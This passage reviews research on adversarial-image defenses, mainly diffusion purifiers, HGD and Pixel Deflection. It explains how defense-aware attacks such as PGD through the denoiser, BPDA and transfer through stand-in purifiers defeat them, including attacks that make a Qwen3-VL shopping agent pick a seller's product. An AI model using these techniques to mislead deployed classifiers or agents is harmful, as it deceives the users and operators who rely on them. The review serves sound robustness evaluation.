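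The measured accuracy of newer purifiers still depends on which defense-aware attack is used. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.83% accuracy for its best purifier under AutoAttack, but 62.13% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step, on the same dataset and with the same budget. Under the PGD attack, the seven earlier purifiers in the comparison kept between 4.56% and 55.76%, with DiffPure at 42.20%. Three classifiers trained on adversarial examples, with extra data and no purifier, kept 61% to 63% under AutoAttack. On the harder ImageNet dataset, *NADD* (2026) reports a record 44.23% for a diffusion purifier that uses much more noise than usual.

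Some of the remaining protection depends on the attacker not knowing the purifier's noise in advance. Hoang and colleagues cite tests in which two basic diffusion purifiers kept only 16.8% and 5.0% when the attacker knew exactly what noise would be added. These figures are too pessimistic for normal use, because an attacker can't know the noise in advance if the defender draws it fresh for every image.

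### Purifiers in front of a shopping agent

Lin and colleagues tested several purifiers against both attackers in November 2026. Their target was an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text as input. The agent sees a web-shop page with five products and must choose the requested one. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product so that the agent picks it instead. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable.

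Without a purifier, the agent chose correctly on about 93% of normal pages, but the oblivious attacks made it choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The oblivious attacker had eight perturbations per page, and a purifier counted as successful only if it withstood the worst of them. The aware attacker started from the oblivious attacker's image and optimized it through the purifier for 60 more steps.

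The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets. Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the parts of the page that the model attends to most. Its stronger setting adds extra noise to the rest of the page. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which removes some perturbations.

| Purifier | Pages | Oblivious attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
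| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3 [1.7, 16.7] |
| Random noise only | 60 | 39.6 [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1 [5.0, 20.0] |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 60 | 85.0 [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8 [38.3, 63.3] |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 87.5 [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5 [45.0, 70.0] |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger | 60 | 89.2 [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8 [70.8, 90.0] |
| SSNI (estimates the noise it needs) | 20 | 45.0 [25.0, 65.0] | 30.0 [10.0, 50.0] |
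| DiffCAP (stops adding noise by a rule) | 20 | 25.0 [10.0, 45.0] | 10.0 [0.0, 25.0] |

JPEG and the normal Divide-and-Conquer setting both lost about 30 points, which left JPEG with 5 of 60 pages correct and Divide-and-Conquer with more than half. Divide-and-Conquer's stronger setting lost only 8 points, but it lowered accuracy on normal pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the normal setting. SSNI and DiffCAP were each tested on 20 pages, which is too few to tell how much they lost.

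The aware attacker also had more attempts, since a page counted as a failure if either the new images or the old one worked. This alone would lower accuracy a little. But adding a ninth oblivious attack to the original eight lowered Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy only from 87.5% to 86.7%, so most of its 30-point loss probably comes from the attacker's knowledge of the defense.

The accuracies against aware attackers are upper bounds, because robust accuracy should describe the worst image within the budget and an attack can fail to find that image. The search is hardest for the diffusion purifiers, because the gradient passes through the denoiser many times, with new noise at every step, and the attack averaged only two noise draws per step. Lin and colleagues ran the attack for 180 steps instead of 60 on 20 pages, with a restart, and accuracy fell by another 15.0 points for the purifier with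 the same noise everywhere and 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. Accuracy on those pages had started at 95% or more, far above the averages in the table, so the check may be a poor guide to pages where the attack was closer to working. They did not report this check for the stronger setting, which makes the 80.8% the least certain of the good results.

JPEG compression kept more of its protective effect in two other 2026 papers that tested attacks optimized to survive it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) attacked four agents that operate computers. On Qwen3-VL, JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimizing the attack through the compression raised it back to 53.3%. On the other three agents, the optimized attack's success rate recovered to between 32.4% and 45.1%. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot-control models by placing an adversarial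 patch in the camera's view. At quality 50, its success rate was 2% when the attack ignored the compression and 28.7% when the attack accounted for it, which is still well below the rate with no defense.

An attacker can also be partly prepared for a defense without knowing it exists. Some of Lin and colleagues' oblivious attacks were built to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites often process photos this way. In a separate test with questions about text in 126 photographs, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding one attack prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered this to 57.1%, even though the attacker still didn't know about the defense and had only guessed a wider range.

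### One purifier standing in for eight

An attacker might know that a system uses a purifier but not which one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this case in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), with eight purifiers in front of the same ImageNet classifier. Their attacker had the classifier but couldn't query the defended system, and crafted every adversarial image through their own small diffusion purifier, which took only three denoising steps. The attack was ordinary PGD with five noise draws per step and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

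The table gives the percentage of 500 images that each defended system got wrong. The oblivious attack is PGD on the bare classifier. The last two columns show attacks built through a stand-in purifier, either a simple averaging filter like the blur above or the small diffusion purifier.

| Purifier in use | No attack | Oblivious | Through averaging filter | Through small diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
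| Averaging filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

Against DiffPure, the oblivious attack raised the share of misclassified images only from 4.8% to 6.0%. An attack developed on a different diffusion purifier raised it to 63.6% against the same classifier and purifier. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4% for this second attack, but that figure includes the undefended classifier. Across the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, compared with about 16% for the oblivious attack.

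Knowing only that a purifier is present isn't enough to beat it, though. Images built through the averaging filter beat other simple filters but had little effect on most of the diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues explain this with maps of the pixels that still affect the output after purification. A weak purifier leaves many such pixels, so the attack may rely on ones that a stronger purifier would neutralize. A strong purifier used as a stand-in leaves fewer, and other purifiers tend to leave the same ones.

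This is much like Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, except that the attacker no longer needs copies of the defender's design. It also means switching at random between different purifiers may protect a system less than one would expect from their variety. The result doesn't cover every purifier, and 42% of the images still failed against ContrastDiff, but the attacker had no access to any of the eight purifiers.

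### When the oblivious test favours the wrong setting

PurSAMERE, the purifier that Hoang and colleagues proposed in February 2026, uses a related noise-removal model. It searches near the incoming image for one that the model can reconstruct well from a slightly noisy copy, rather than sending the image through a long random process. Its random numbers are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output, and the attacker in the white-box test knows those numbers.

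The main setting is the search radius, which is the maximum $L_2$ distance the purifier may move the image. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74. A radius of 2 is therefore just enough to undo the largest possible attack, and a radius of 3 leaves some room. The table gives accuracy in percent when each attacker takes 20 PGD steps.

| Search radius | Normal images | Oblivious attacker | White-box attacker |
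|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

A developer who had only the first two columns of results would choose a radius of 2, which is the best setting on normal images and against the oblivious attacker. It is also the worst against the white-box attacker, by 21 points. The oblivious attack lowers accuracy so little at every radius that its column mostly repeats the accuracy on normal images. Lin and colleagues' results have a milder version of this problem. Their two Divide-and-Conquer settings were less than 2 points apart against the oblivious attacker and 23 points apart against the aware one.

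The white-box column may overstate how much the larger radius helps. PurSAMERE's search is hard to differentiate, so Hoang and colleagues ran the real purifier to get its output but computed the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It is reasonable when the purifier barely alters the image, but becomes less accurate as the purifier changes the image more. Some of the rise from 48% to 69% could therefore come from a less accurate gradient.

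Hoang and colleagues repeated the attack with 200 steps on 1,000 images at radius 3, and accuracy was 67.9%, about the same as with 20. But more steps don't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. Wang and colleagues tried the same shortcut in their transfer test. It worked fairly well against the simple filters, but DiffPure got only 15.8% of the images wrong, compared with 63.6% when the attacker used real gradients through the stand-in purifier. PurSAMERE isn't DiffPure, and its robustness may be real, but it would take an attack with a better gradient to settle the question.

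## Is it fair to attack a defense with knowledge its authors ruled out?

A defense that fails against an aware attacker may still do what its authors promised, if they only promised to stop attackers who don't know about it. Two purifiers from CVPR 2018 are good test cases. Their authors reported high accuracy against attacks they called white-box. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of both to 0% with attacks that used knowledge of the defense, which the original attacks had ignored.

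### HGD: a denoiser that watches the classifier

The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser (HGD), from Liao and colleagues, is a neural network that predicts the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it. They first trained such a network to make the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ match the original $x$ pixel by pixel. On images with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, it removed over 60% of the pixel difference, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the label.

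HGD therefore compares what the classifier computes from the two images:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$ of the classifier. In the main version of HGD, this layer is the logits. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat has logits of 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". A cleaned image that looks almost perfect but has logits of 5 and 7 gets a loss of 4 + 3 = 7. A grainier one with logits of 8.5 and 4 gets a loss of 0.5, so training favours it. HGD's cleaned images were further from the originals, in pixels, than the adversarial images were. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser works partly by adding a helpful perturbation.

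They trained HGD on 210,000 adversarial images, made by applying seven attacks to 30,000 ImageNet photographs, and left the classifier (Inception v3) unchanged. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet. Each column for attacked images gives the average accuracy over a one-step and a four-step attack.

| Defense | Normal images | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Transfer from another network, 4/255 | Transfer from another network, 16/255 |
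|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| HGD | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The attacker in the two oblivious columns builds the images on the target classifier or on a group of networks that includes it. Liao and colleagues call these attacks white-box but concede in a footnote that they are oblivious. In the abstract, they claim more robustness to "either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks" without this qualification. They also argue that black-box defenses are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems.

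The oblivious columns are a weak test even for an oblivious attacker, because both attacks were among the seven used to train HGD, though on different photographs. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defense only on attacks from its training probably overstates its robustness. HGD did about as well in the transfer columns, which are better evidence because the attacker used a network that played no part in training.

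HGD's advantage over adversarial training was much smaller against stronger transfer attacks. In their supplement, Liao and colleagues built attacks on five networks at once. At a perturbation size of 16/255, HGD led the adversarially trained classifier by 20.3 points against the one-step attack, but by only 0.1 points (59.4% to 59.3%) against the eight-step attack. They describe HGD's lead in this experiment as large, which is true only of the one-step attacks.

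### Pixel Deflection: a few misplaced pixels

The other defense, from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018), needs no training. It relies on the observation that classifiers tolerate a few wrong pixels. It picks a random pixel, overwrites it with another random pixel from a small square around it, and repeats this 100 times, which changes about 0.1% of the image.

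Attacks usually change the whole image, while the classifier relies mostly on the part that contains the object. Pixel Deflection therefore mostly overwrites background pixels. It uses the classifier's internal activations to score each pixel from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to belong to an object, then skips the pixel with that probability. When it picks a pixel with a score of 0.9, it overwrites that pixel only 10% of the time.

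A second step removes noise added by the attacker and by the defense itself. It rewrites the image as a sum of small wave patterns (wavelets) and moves each pattern's weight towards zero by a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 turns weights of 5, −1 and 0.4 into 4.5, −0.5 and 0. This removes faint patterns and barely changes strong ones, which usually contain the picture's main content.

Prakash and colleagues tested six attacks on ImageNet photographs that their classifier labeled correctly before any attack. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the attacks.

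| Attack | No defense | Pixel Deflection, one run | Pixel Deflection, majority of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal images) | 100 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.8 | 92.7 | 98.0 |

This attacker's knowledge is harder to determine than the HGD attacker's. Prakash and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who can see the classifier's weights, and the definition doesn't mention the defense. In a comparison with other defenses, they call the attacks black-box because the attack is "not aware of the defense techniques". The paper therefore uses both names for the same kind of attack on the undefended classifier.

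Yet they warn in their introduction that attackers can easily get past a differentiable defense by computing the gradient through it, and they present Pixel Deflection as an improvement because nobody can differentiate its random replacement of pixels. That argument only matters if the attacker knows about the defense, but none of their tests included an attacker who tried to get around the missing gradient.

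They also left out PGD, saying it doesn't scale well to large images. This reason is odd, because they included iterative FGSM, which Carlini and colleagues describe as nearly identical to PGD except for PGD's random starting point.

### Both defenses at 0%

HGD is an ordinary differentiable network, so Athalye and Carlini ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, with no modification. Pixel Deflection required one extra step, the BPDA shortcut that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had introduced two months earlier. In its simplest version, it computes the gradient as if the defense returned the image unchanged. If $g$ is the preprocessing step and $f$ the classifier, the approximation is

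$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

An attacker can use an approximate gradient against a defense that replaces only one pixel in a thousand. The gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but it is still accurate enough to produce an adversarial example over many steps.

Both defenses had 0% accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker changed each pixel by at most 4/255. When the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, the attack succeeded on 100% of images against HGD and 97% against Pixel Deflection. Because Pixel Deflection is random, Athalye and Carlini counted a success only if the system gave the target label in nine runs out of ten.

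They call their distortion limit stricter than those in the original papers. This is right for Pixel Deflection, because a change of at most 4/255 per pixel has a root-mean-square size of at most 0.016, and Prakash and colleagues had allowed 0.02 to 0.04. For HGD, 4/255 equals the smaller of the two limits that Liao and colleagues tested. But the exact limit hardly matters for HGD, because Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already reduced its accuracy to 0% at 2/255 by running PGD through the whole system. At the same limit, HGD was 75% accurate against attacks on the classifier alone.

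Uesato and colleagues define a model's *obscurity* to an attack as its true adversarial risk (its average loss on the worst allowed inputs) minus the risk measured with that attack. In terms of accuracy, HGD's obscurity to the oblivious attack was 75 points, which was all of its apparent robustness.

The result shouldn't have been a surprise. Uesato and colleagues point out that Gu and Rigazio had found the same pattern on MNIST in 2014. In that work, an autoencoder stopped oblivious attacks, but the combined system was easier for a white-box attacker to fool than the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite Gu and Rigazio's paper as the first to propose denoising autoencoders as a defense.

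Neither team seems to have published a reply. Both attack papers thank Liao for discussing HGD, and Athalye and Carlini also thank Prakash. The description of HGD's public code, TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*, doesn't mention either attack. It calls the code the winning entry in a 2017 competition, and that win is the best evidence in HGD's favour.

### What the NIPS 2017 competitors knew

Google Brain organized the competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, so that independent teams would attack each other's defenses. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call this a much better simulation of real security than a test by a defense's own authors. (Liao and other members of the HGD team are among the report's authors.)

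Teams submitted attacks and defenses as programs. Each attack received photographs in batches of 100, along with a distortion limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and had 500 seconds to return images likely to fool an "unknown classifier". It could not query the defenses. The organizers then ran every defense on the images from every attack. The final round used 5,000 secret photographs and included 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

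These attackers were not oblivious in the sense used here, although Uesato and colleagues call them that. The competitors knew they would face defenses, because defenses had their own track, and they could prepare for any published method. But they didn't know which classifier a team had used or what the team had put in front of it. Liao and colleagues published HGD in December 2017, two months after the deadline.

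The one exception was the organizers' baseline defense, a network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains a classifier on adversarial images made using several other networks. The network's developers released it after the first practice round, and anyone could then attack it with full knowledge.

Each defense's official score was its average accuracy over all attacks. The organizers later also computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that reduced it most.

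| Team | Rank | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy against its worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (HGD) | 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| erko | 4 | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Baseline | 56 | 77.3 | 1.9 |

HGD had the best average score, but one attack with no access to the classifier or the denoiser fooled it on 88% of the images. Among the top four teams, a higher average went with a lower worst-case score. The defense with the best worst-case score ranked 24th. The baseline had the lowest worst-case score in the table, as one would expect of the only defense that attackers could inspect.

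The average overstates the defenses' strength because it includes many weak attacks. The best targeted attack produced the target label only 40% of the time, and the organizers' sample FGSM attack fooled the defenses 35% of the time. A real attacker would choose a strong attack and wouldn't care how well a defense handles weak ones.

HGD's entry was also well prepared for the attacks it was likely to face. According to the supplement by Liao and colleagues, the team trained its denoisers mainly on iterative attacks against groups of up to eight public networks. The same team won both attack tracks, and it built its untargeted attack on what appear to be the same eight networks. Training on the stand-ins that a good competitor would choose was sensible and within the rules, but it means the score partly measures how well the team guessed what others would do. The score also can't be attributed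 to the denoiser alone, because the entry averaged the logits of four protected networks, two of them adversarially trained.

Later transfer attacks were stronger. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an average success rate of 73.0% against six models, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack. The six models include the top three defenses and an undefended network, so the average isn't a success rate against HGD.

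People who knew about both kinds of result didn't think they conflicted. Kurakin and colleagues write that denoising fails when the attacker is aware of it, but that HGD's win shows denoising can work in practice in the black-box case. Uesato and colleagues reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, but in the same paper they credit it with real progress against black-box attacks.

### Two rules in tension

Carlini and colleagues give a rule for people who attack defenses: stay within the threat model that the defense states. Their example is a defense that claims to resist changes with an $L_2$ norm of up to 1.5. Someone who fools it with changes of less than 0.1 in $L_\infty$ has done useful research but hasn't broken the defense, which never claimed to resist such changes. (Small changes to every pixel can still add up to a large $L_2$ norm.)

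Based on Kerckhoffs' principle, they also say that people who build defenses must assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even in a black-box threat model.

An attacker can usually follow one rule and a defender the other, but the rules conflict when a defender states that the attacker is unaware of the defense. Any adaptive attack is then outside the threat model, so it can't count as a break, but Carlini and colleagues reject that threat model. They don't say which rule takes precedence. Their example is a distortion limit, which a defender may choose fairly freely, and they don't allow the same freedom over whether the attacker knows about the defense.

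The simplest way to reconcile the rules is to use the one for attackers to judge whether a claim is false, and the one for defenders to judge whether it was worth making. Bypassing HGD with the denoiser's gradient doesn't show that Liao and colleagues misreported its accuracy against oblivious attacks, but that accuracy doesn't show that HGD is secure.

Athalye and Carlini had recently followed the rule for attackers more strictly. In a paper with Wagner, they tested defenses from another 2018 conference, each under its own threat model, and left out *Ensemble Adversarial Training* because it claimed only black-box security. They could have left out HGD for a similar reason, but they quoted its footnote and attacked it anyway. They argued that security against an unaware attacker isn't useful, but that doesn't make HGD's claim false.

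They could have justified the attack better by pointing out that HGD's abstract claims white-box robustness. Athalye and colleagues, like most researchers, take a white-box attacker to have full access to both the classifier and the defense. Anyone who read only the abstract would expect HGD to withstand the attack that broke it. Testing a defense against the usual meaning of its label seems fair, as long as the attackers state which claim they have refuted. Athalye and Carlini mostly did this by saying that the defenses are ineffective "in the white-box threat model", although their conclusion drops the qualifier and calls both "not robust to adversarial examples".

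### False, too weak or mislabelled

"Broken" can mean three things. A claim is *false* if an attack within the stated threat model defeats the defense. It is *true but too weak* if the defense holds up only within a threat model that excludes attackers it would have to face. It is *mislabelled* if the tests support it but its name implies a stronger claim. More than one of these can apply to the same paper, because a paper can make several claims.

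| Claim | Attack that challenges it | Within the stated threat model? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet resists a grey-box attacker | Carlini and Wagner's, built on 32 copies | Yes | False |
| MagNet's results carry over to other oblivious attacks | Lu and colleagues' $L_1$-based attack | Yes | False, at least for retrained copies |
| HGD resists oblivious attacks | PGD through the whole system | No | True in the tests, but too weak |
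| HGD resists white-box attacks | PGD through the whole system | Only in the usual sense of "white-box" | Mislabelled |
| Pixel Deflection resists attacks on the bare classifier | PGD with BPDA | No | True in the tests, but too weak |
| Pixel Deflection stops attackers from using its gradient | PGD with BPDA | Yes | False |

MagNet is the easiest case, because Meng and Chen spelled out what their grey-box attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner gave their attacker that knowledge and no more, so Meng and Chen couldn't call the attack unfair. A white-box attack would have refuted nothing, since Meng and Chen had already run one and reported that MagNet failed. Specifying the attacker's knowledge so precisely was good scientific practice, because it made the defense easy to refute.

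HGD's white-box claim is not simply false, but only because a footnote narrows it to oblivious attackers. Even against such attackers, if robustness means accuracy on the worst image that a permitted attacker can find, the competition entry was at most 11.8% robust against people who had seen neither its networks nor its denoisers. These attackers were within the threat model, so the rule for attackers does not exclude this result. The remaining claim is that HGD, on average, handled the attacks people entered in 2017 better than any of its rivals did.

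The complaint of unfairness is weakest for Pixel Deflection. Prakash and colleagues mention an unaware attacker only when they compare defenses, and their argument for the design assumes an attacker who knows about it but can't differentiate it. Athalye and Carlini were attackers of this kind, and their attack used less distortion than the original tests allowed.

Mislabelling can do lasting damage, because later readers copy the label and leave out the qualification. The website robust-ml lists Pixel Deflection (claimed accuracy 81%) and HGD (75%) among published white-box defenses, next to defenses whose authors did test an attacker with full knowledge. Seven years after the attacks, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes HGD as making a classifier more robust to white-box and black-box attacks.

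## Does security against an unaware attacker mean anything?

A defense can stop oblivious attackers, as HGD mostly did. Whether that protects anyone depends on who attacks and what they learn about the defense, but part of the answer follows from logic alone.

As Carlini and Wagner noted for detectors, an aware attacker can always fall back on the oblivious attack. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of attacks available to the oblivious attacker and $\mathcal{A}$ the set available to the aware one, then $\mathcal{A}$ contains all of $\mathcal{O}$, so

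$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{accuracy}(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{O}} \text{accuracy}(a)$$

Robust accuracy against the oblivious attacker is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy against the aware one, so a low score shows that the defense is weak against both. When Lin and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of their shopping agent, the agent kept 40.0% accuracy against oblivious attackers, so its accuracy against aware ones could be no higher. But a high score leaves accuracy against aware attackers largely undetermined. HGD had 75% accuracy against oblivious attackers and 0% against aware ones, while the stronger setting of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier had 89% and 81%.

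The inequality compares the best attacks that each attacker could mount, but testers can run only the attacks they thought of. An aware attack with a poor gradient can do worse than the oblivious one, and the lower robustness figure is still the one to believe in that case. The oblivious figure can also be too high. MagNet had stopped ten oblivious attacks on MNIST before Lu and colleagues used a new oblivious attack to get 90% of their images past a copy of it.

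### The case against

When Athalye and Carlini broke HGD and Pixel Deflection, they dismissed the oblivious attacker as extremely weak and noted that many published defenses already stop it. They also expected any serious attacker to consider that a defense might be in place and to look for a way around it.

Many defenses already pass tests against unaware attackers, but this is mainly a reason not to publish another one. Even a 3×3 blur made 80% of oblivious attacks on MNIST fail, so passing is no evidence of a new idea. A company that needs protection doesn't care whether its defense is original. For security, the important claim is about serious attackers, and because it is a claim about people, it could be false.

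The oblivious attacker is also weak only in not knowing about the defense, since it has every parameter of the classifier and most real attackers don't. Someone who stole the classifier from a company's servers would probably find the purifier there too. It is most plausible that an attacker would know the classifier but not the defense when only the classifier is public.

Carlini and colleagues go further and see "no justification" for studying this attacker. In their view, stopping it is a bare minimum and doesn't suggest that a defense will stop other attackers. They report that Carlini and Wagner, who had used the attacker in 2017 only to show how weak some detectors were, regret not making that purpose explicit. They ask researchers to stop citing the 2017 paper in support of the threat model.

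They say this applies whether the purpose of a test is security, measuring worst-case behaviour or comparing machines with people. They are clearly right about the last two. A developer who worries about rare accidents uses an attack to search for failures, because a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one that occurs once in a billion inputs. Hiding part of the system makes that search less effective. Security is different because the attacker is a person who may really be unaware of the defense.

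### What is a suspicion worth?

A serious attacker might suspect that a model is defended without knowing anything about the defense. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much that suspicion helps the attacker, using nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers. Their attacker builds adversarial images on a surrogate model, which is either an ordinary classifier or one with a published defense. The surrogate's defense doesn't have to match the target's.

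The table shows the target's error rate (%) under VNI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM that was among the best attacks on defended models.

| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Undefended | 85.6 | 15.7 | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 29.8 | 29.5 | 34.8 | 36.4 |

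On CIFAR-10, an attacker who assumes there is no defense adds 3.4 points of error to a defended target, while one who builds the adversarial images on a different defended model adds 17.2 points. The robustness of that other model made little difference, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the model carefully.

Fenaux and colleagues then asked what a defender gains by keeping the existence of a defense secret. They modelled this as a game in which each side reasons about the other. On CIFAR-10, the defender does best by always using a defense, since an undefended model risks 85.6% error. The attacker can work this out without a leak and choose a defended surrogate, so secrecy does not reduce the 29.5% error they cause.

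Keeping a defense secret helps slightly on ImageNet. If the attacker knows that the target has a defense, the best attack causes 36.41% error. If the defender hides whether the model is defended and leaves it undefended 11.7% of the time, the attacker has to plan for both cases, and the error falls to 36.23%. Across single attacks on either dataset, secrecy helped the defender by at most 1.04 points. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency about defenses can harm security. That's true in their game, but the effect is tiny, and few operators would turn off a defense at random to get it.

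A defender gains hardly anything when an attacker is unsure about the defense, but much more when the attacker never considers one. When Fenaux and colleagues restricted the attacker to undefended surrogates, the best attack caused 12.6 points less error on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points less on ImageNet. These results support Athalye and Carlini's view of serious attackers, at least for defended classifiers of the kind in this study. Suspecting a defense can help the attacker even more when the defense is a purifier. Wang and colleagues raised the average error of eight purified systems from about 16% to 79.5% by attacking through a stand-in purifier of their own.

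### Attackers who only have public models

Lin and colleagues give the most natural example of an unaware attacker. A shopping agent runs on an open model, and any seller in the shop can download that model, alter a product photo and upload the altered photo. The seller never sees the agent's software and may never learn that a purifier cleans the page before the agent reads it.

But the seller may not stay ignorant. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a content provider who learns which transformation the agent applies can attack through it, and they make robustness against such attackers one of their three requirements for a purifier. Even without a leak, a seller could become suspicious. If an altered photo works every time on the downloaded model but never increases sales, the obvious explanation is that something changes the photo before it reaches the agent's model. The seller could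 then try a purifier, since the diffusion model inside these purifiers can be downloaded publicly.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) define an attacker of this general type more carefully in *PubDef*. Their attacker can download every public model for the task and run known attacks on it, but can't train a network or send the target many queries. They chose these limits because a company can keep its own weights secret and limit or monitor queries, but can't stop anyone from downloading another model.

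Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and picks the most effective combination of public model and attack. They limit what the attacker can do, which is usually easier to justify than limiting what the attacker knows.

Their defense, also called PubDef, trains a classifier on adversarial images made using a few public models. For CIFAR-10 they used four: an ordinary classifier, two that other researchers had trained to resist $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes, and one trained to handle corrupted images. They first considered training a separate classifier against each of the four and choosing among them at random, much as MagNet does with its autoencoders. With the best possible selection probabilities, this gave 73.0% accuracy. A single classifier trained against all four had between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy, depending on the attack.

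They then tested PubDef with 264 transfer attacks, using 11 methods on 24 public models. The table shows percent accuracy on normal images and under the most effective of these attacks.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, normal | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

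PubDef loses almost no accuracy on normal images and does far better than adversarial training against this attacker, but its accuracy against a white-box attacker is 0%. Athalye and Carlini had found that defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too, but PubDef is a good counterexample.

Sitawarin and colleagues warn that PubDef is unsuitable if the developer ships the model to users, who can extract the weights. They also say that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private surrogate, perhaps by using the target to label the training images.

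Wide adoption would probably also weaken PubDef. None of the 24 public models had been trained with it, because the method was new. Its code is public, so anyone can now train such a model and upload it, making it a public model that the attacker may use. Fenaux and colleagues' results suggest that a PubDef model would be a better surrogate than an ordinary classifier.

### What do real attackers do?

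Evidence about real attackers is limited. The best-known study is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022), by a team from universities and industry. The team first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then obtained logs from a security company whose image classifiers look for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted domains. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, stopping when they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, and worked out what had caused the uncertain results.

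The tricks were simple. Attackers changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, used a blurry logo in 23, and cropped something in 20. Others stretched the logo, replaced it or left it out. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used some of these methods against text-reading software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues think gradients are an unlikely explanation for any of this, but they don't claim certainty, since only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. In the slides for a 2023 talk, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

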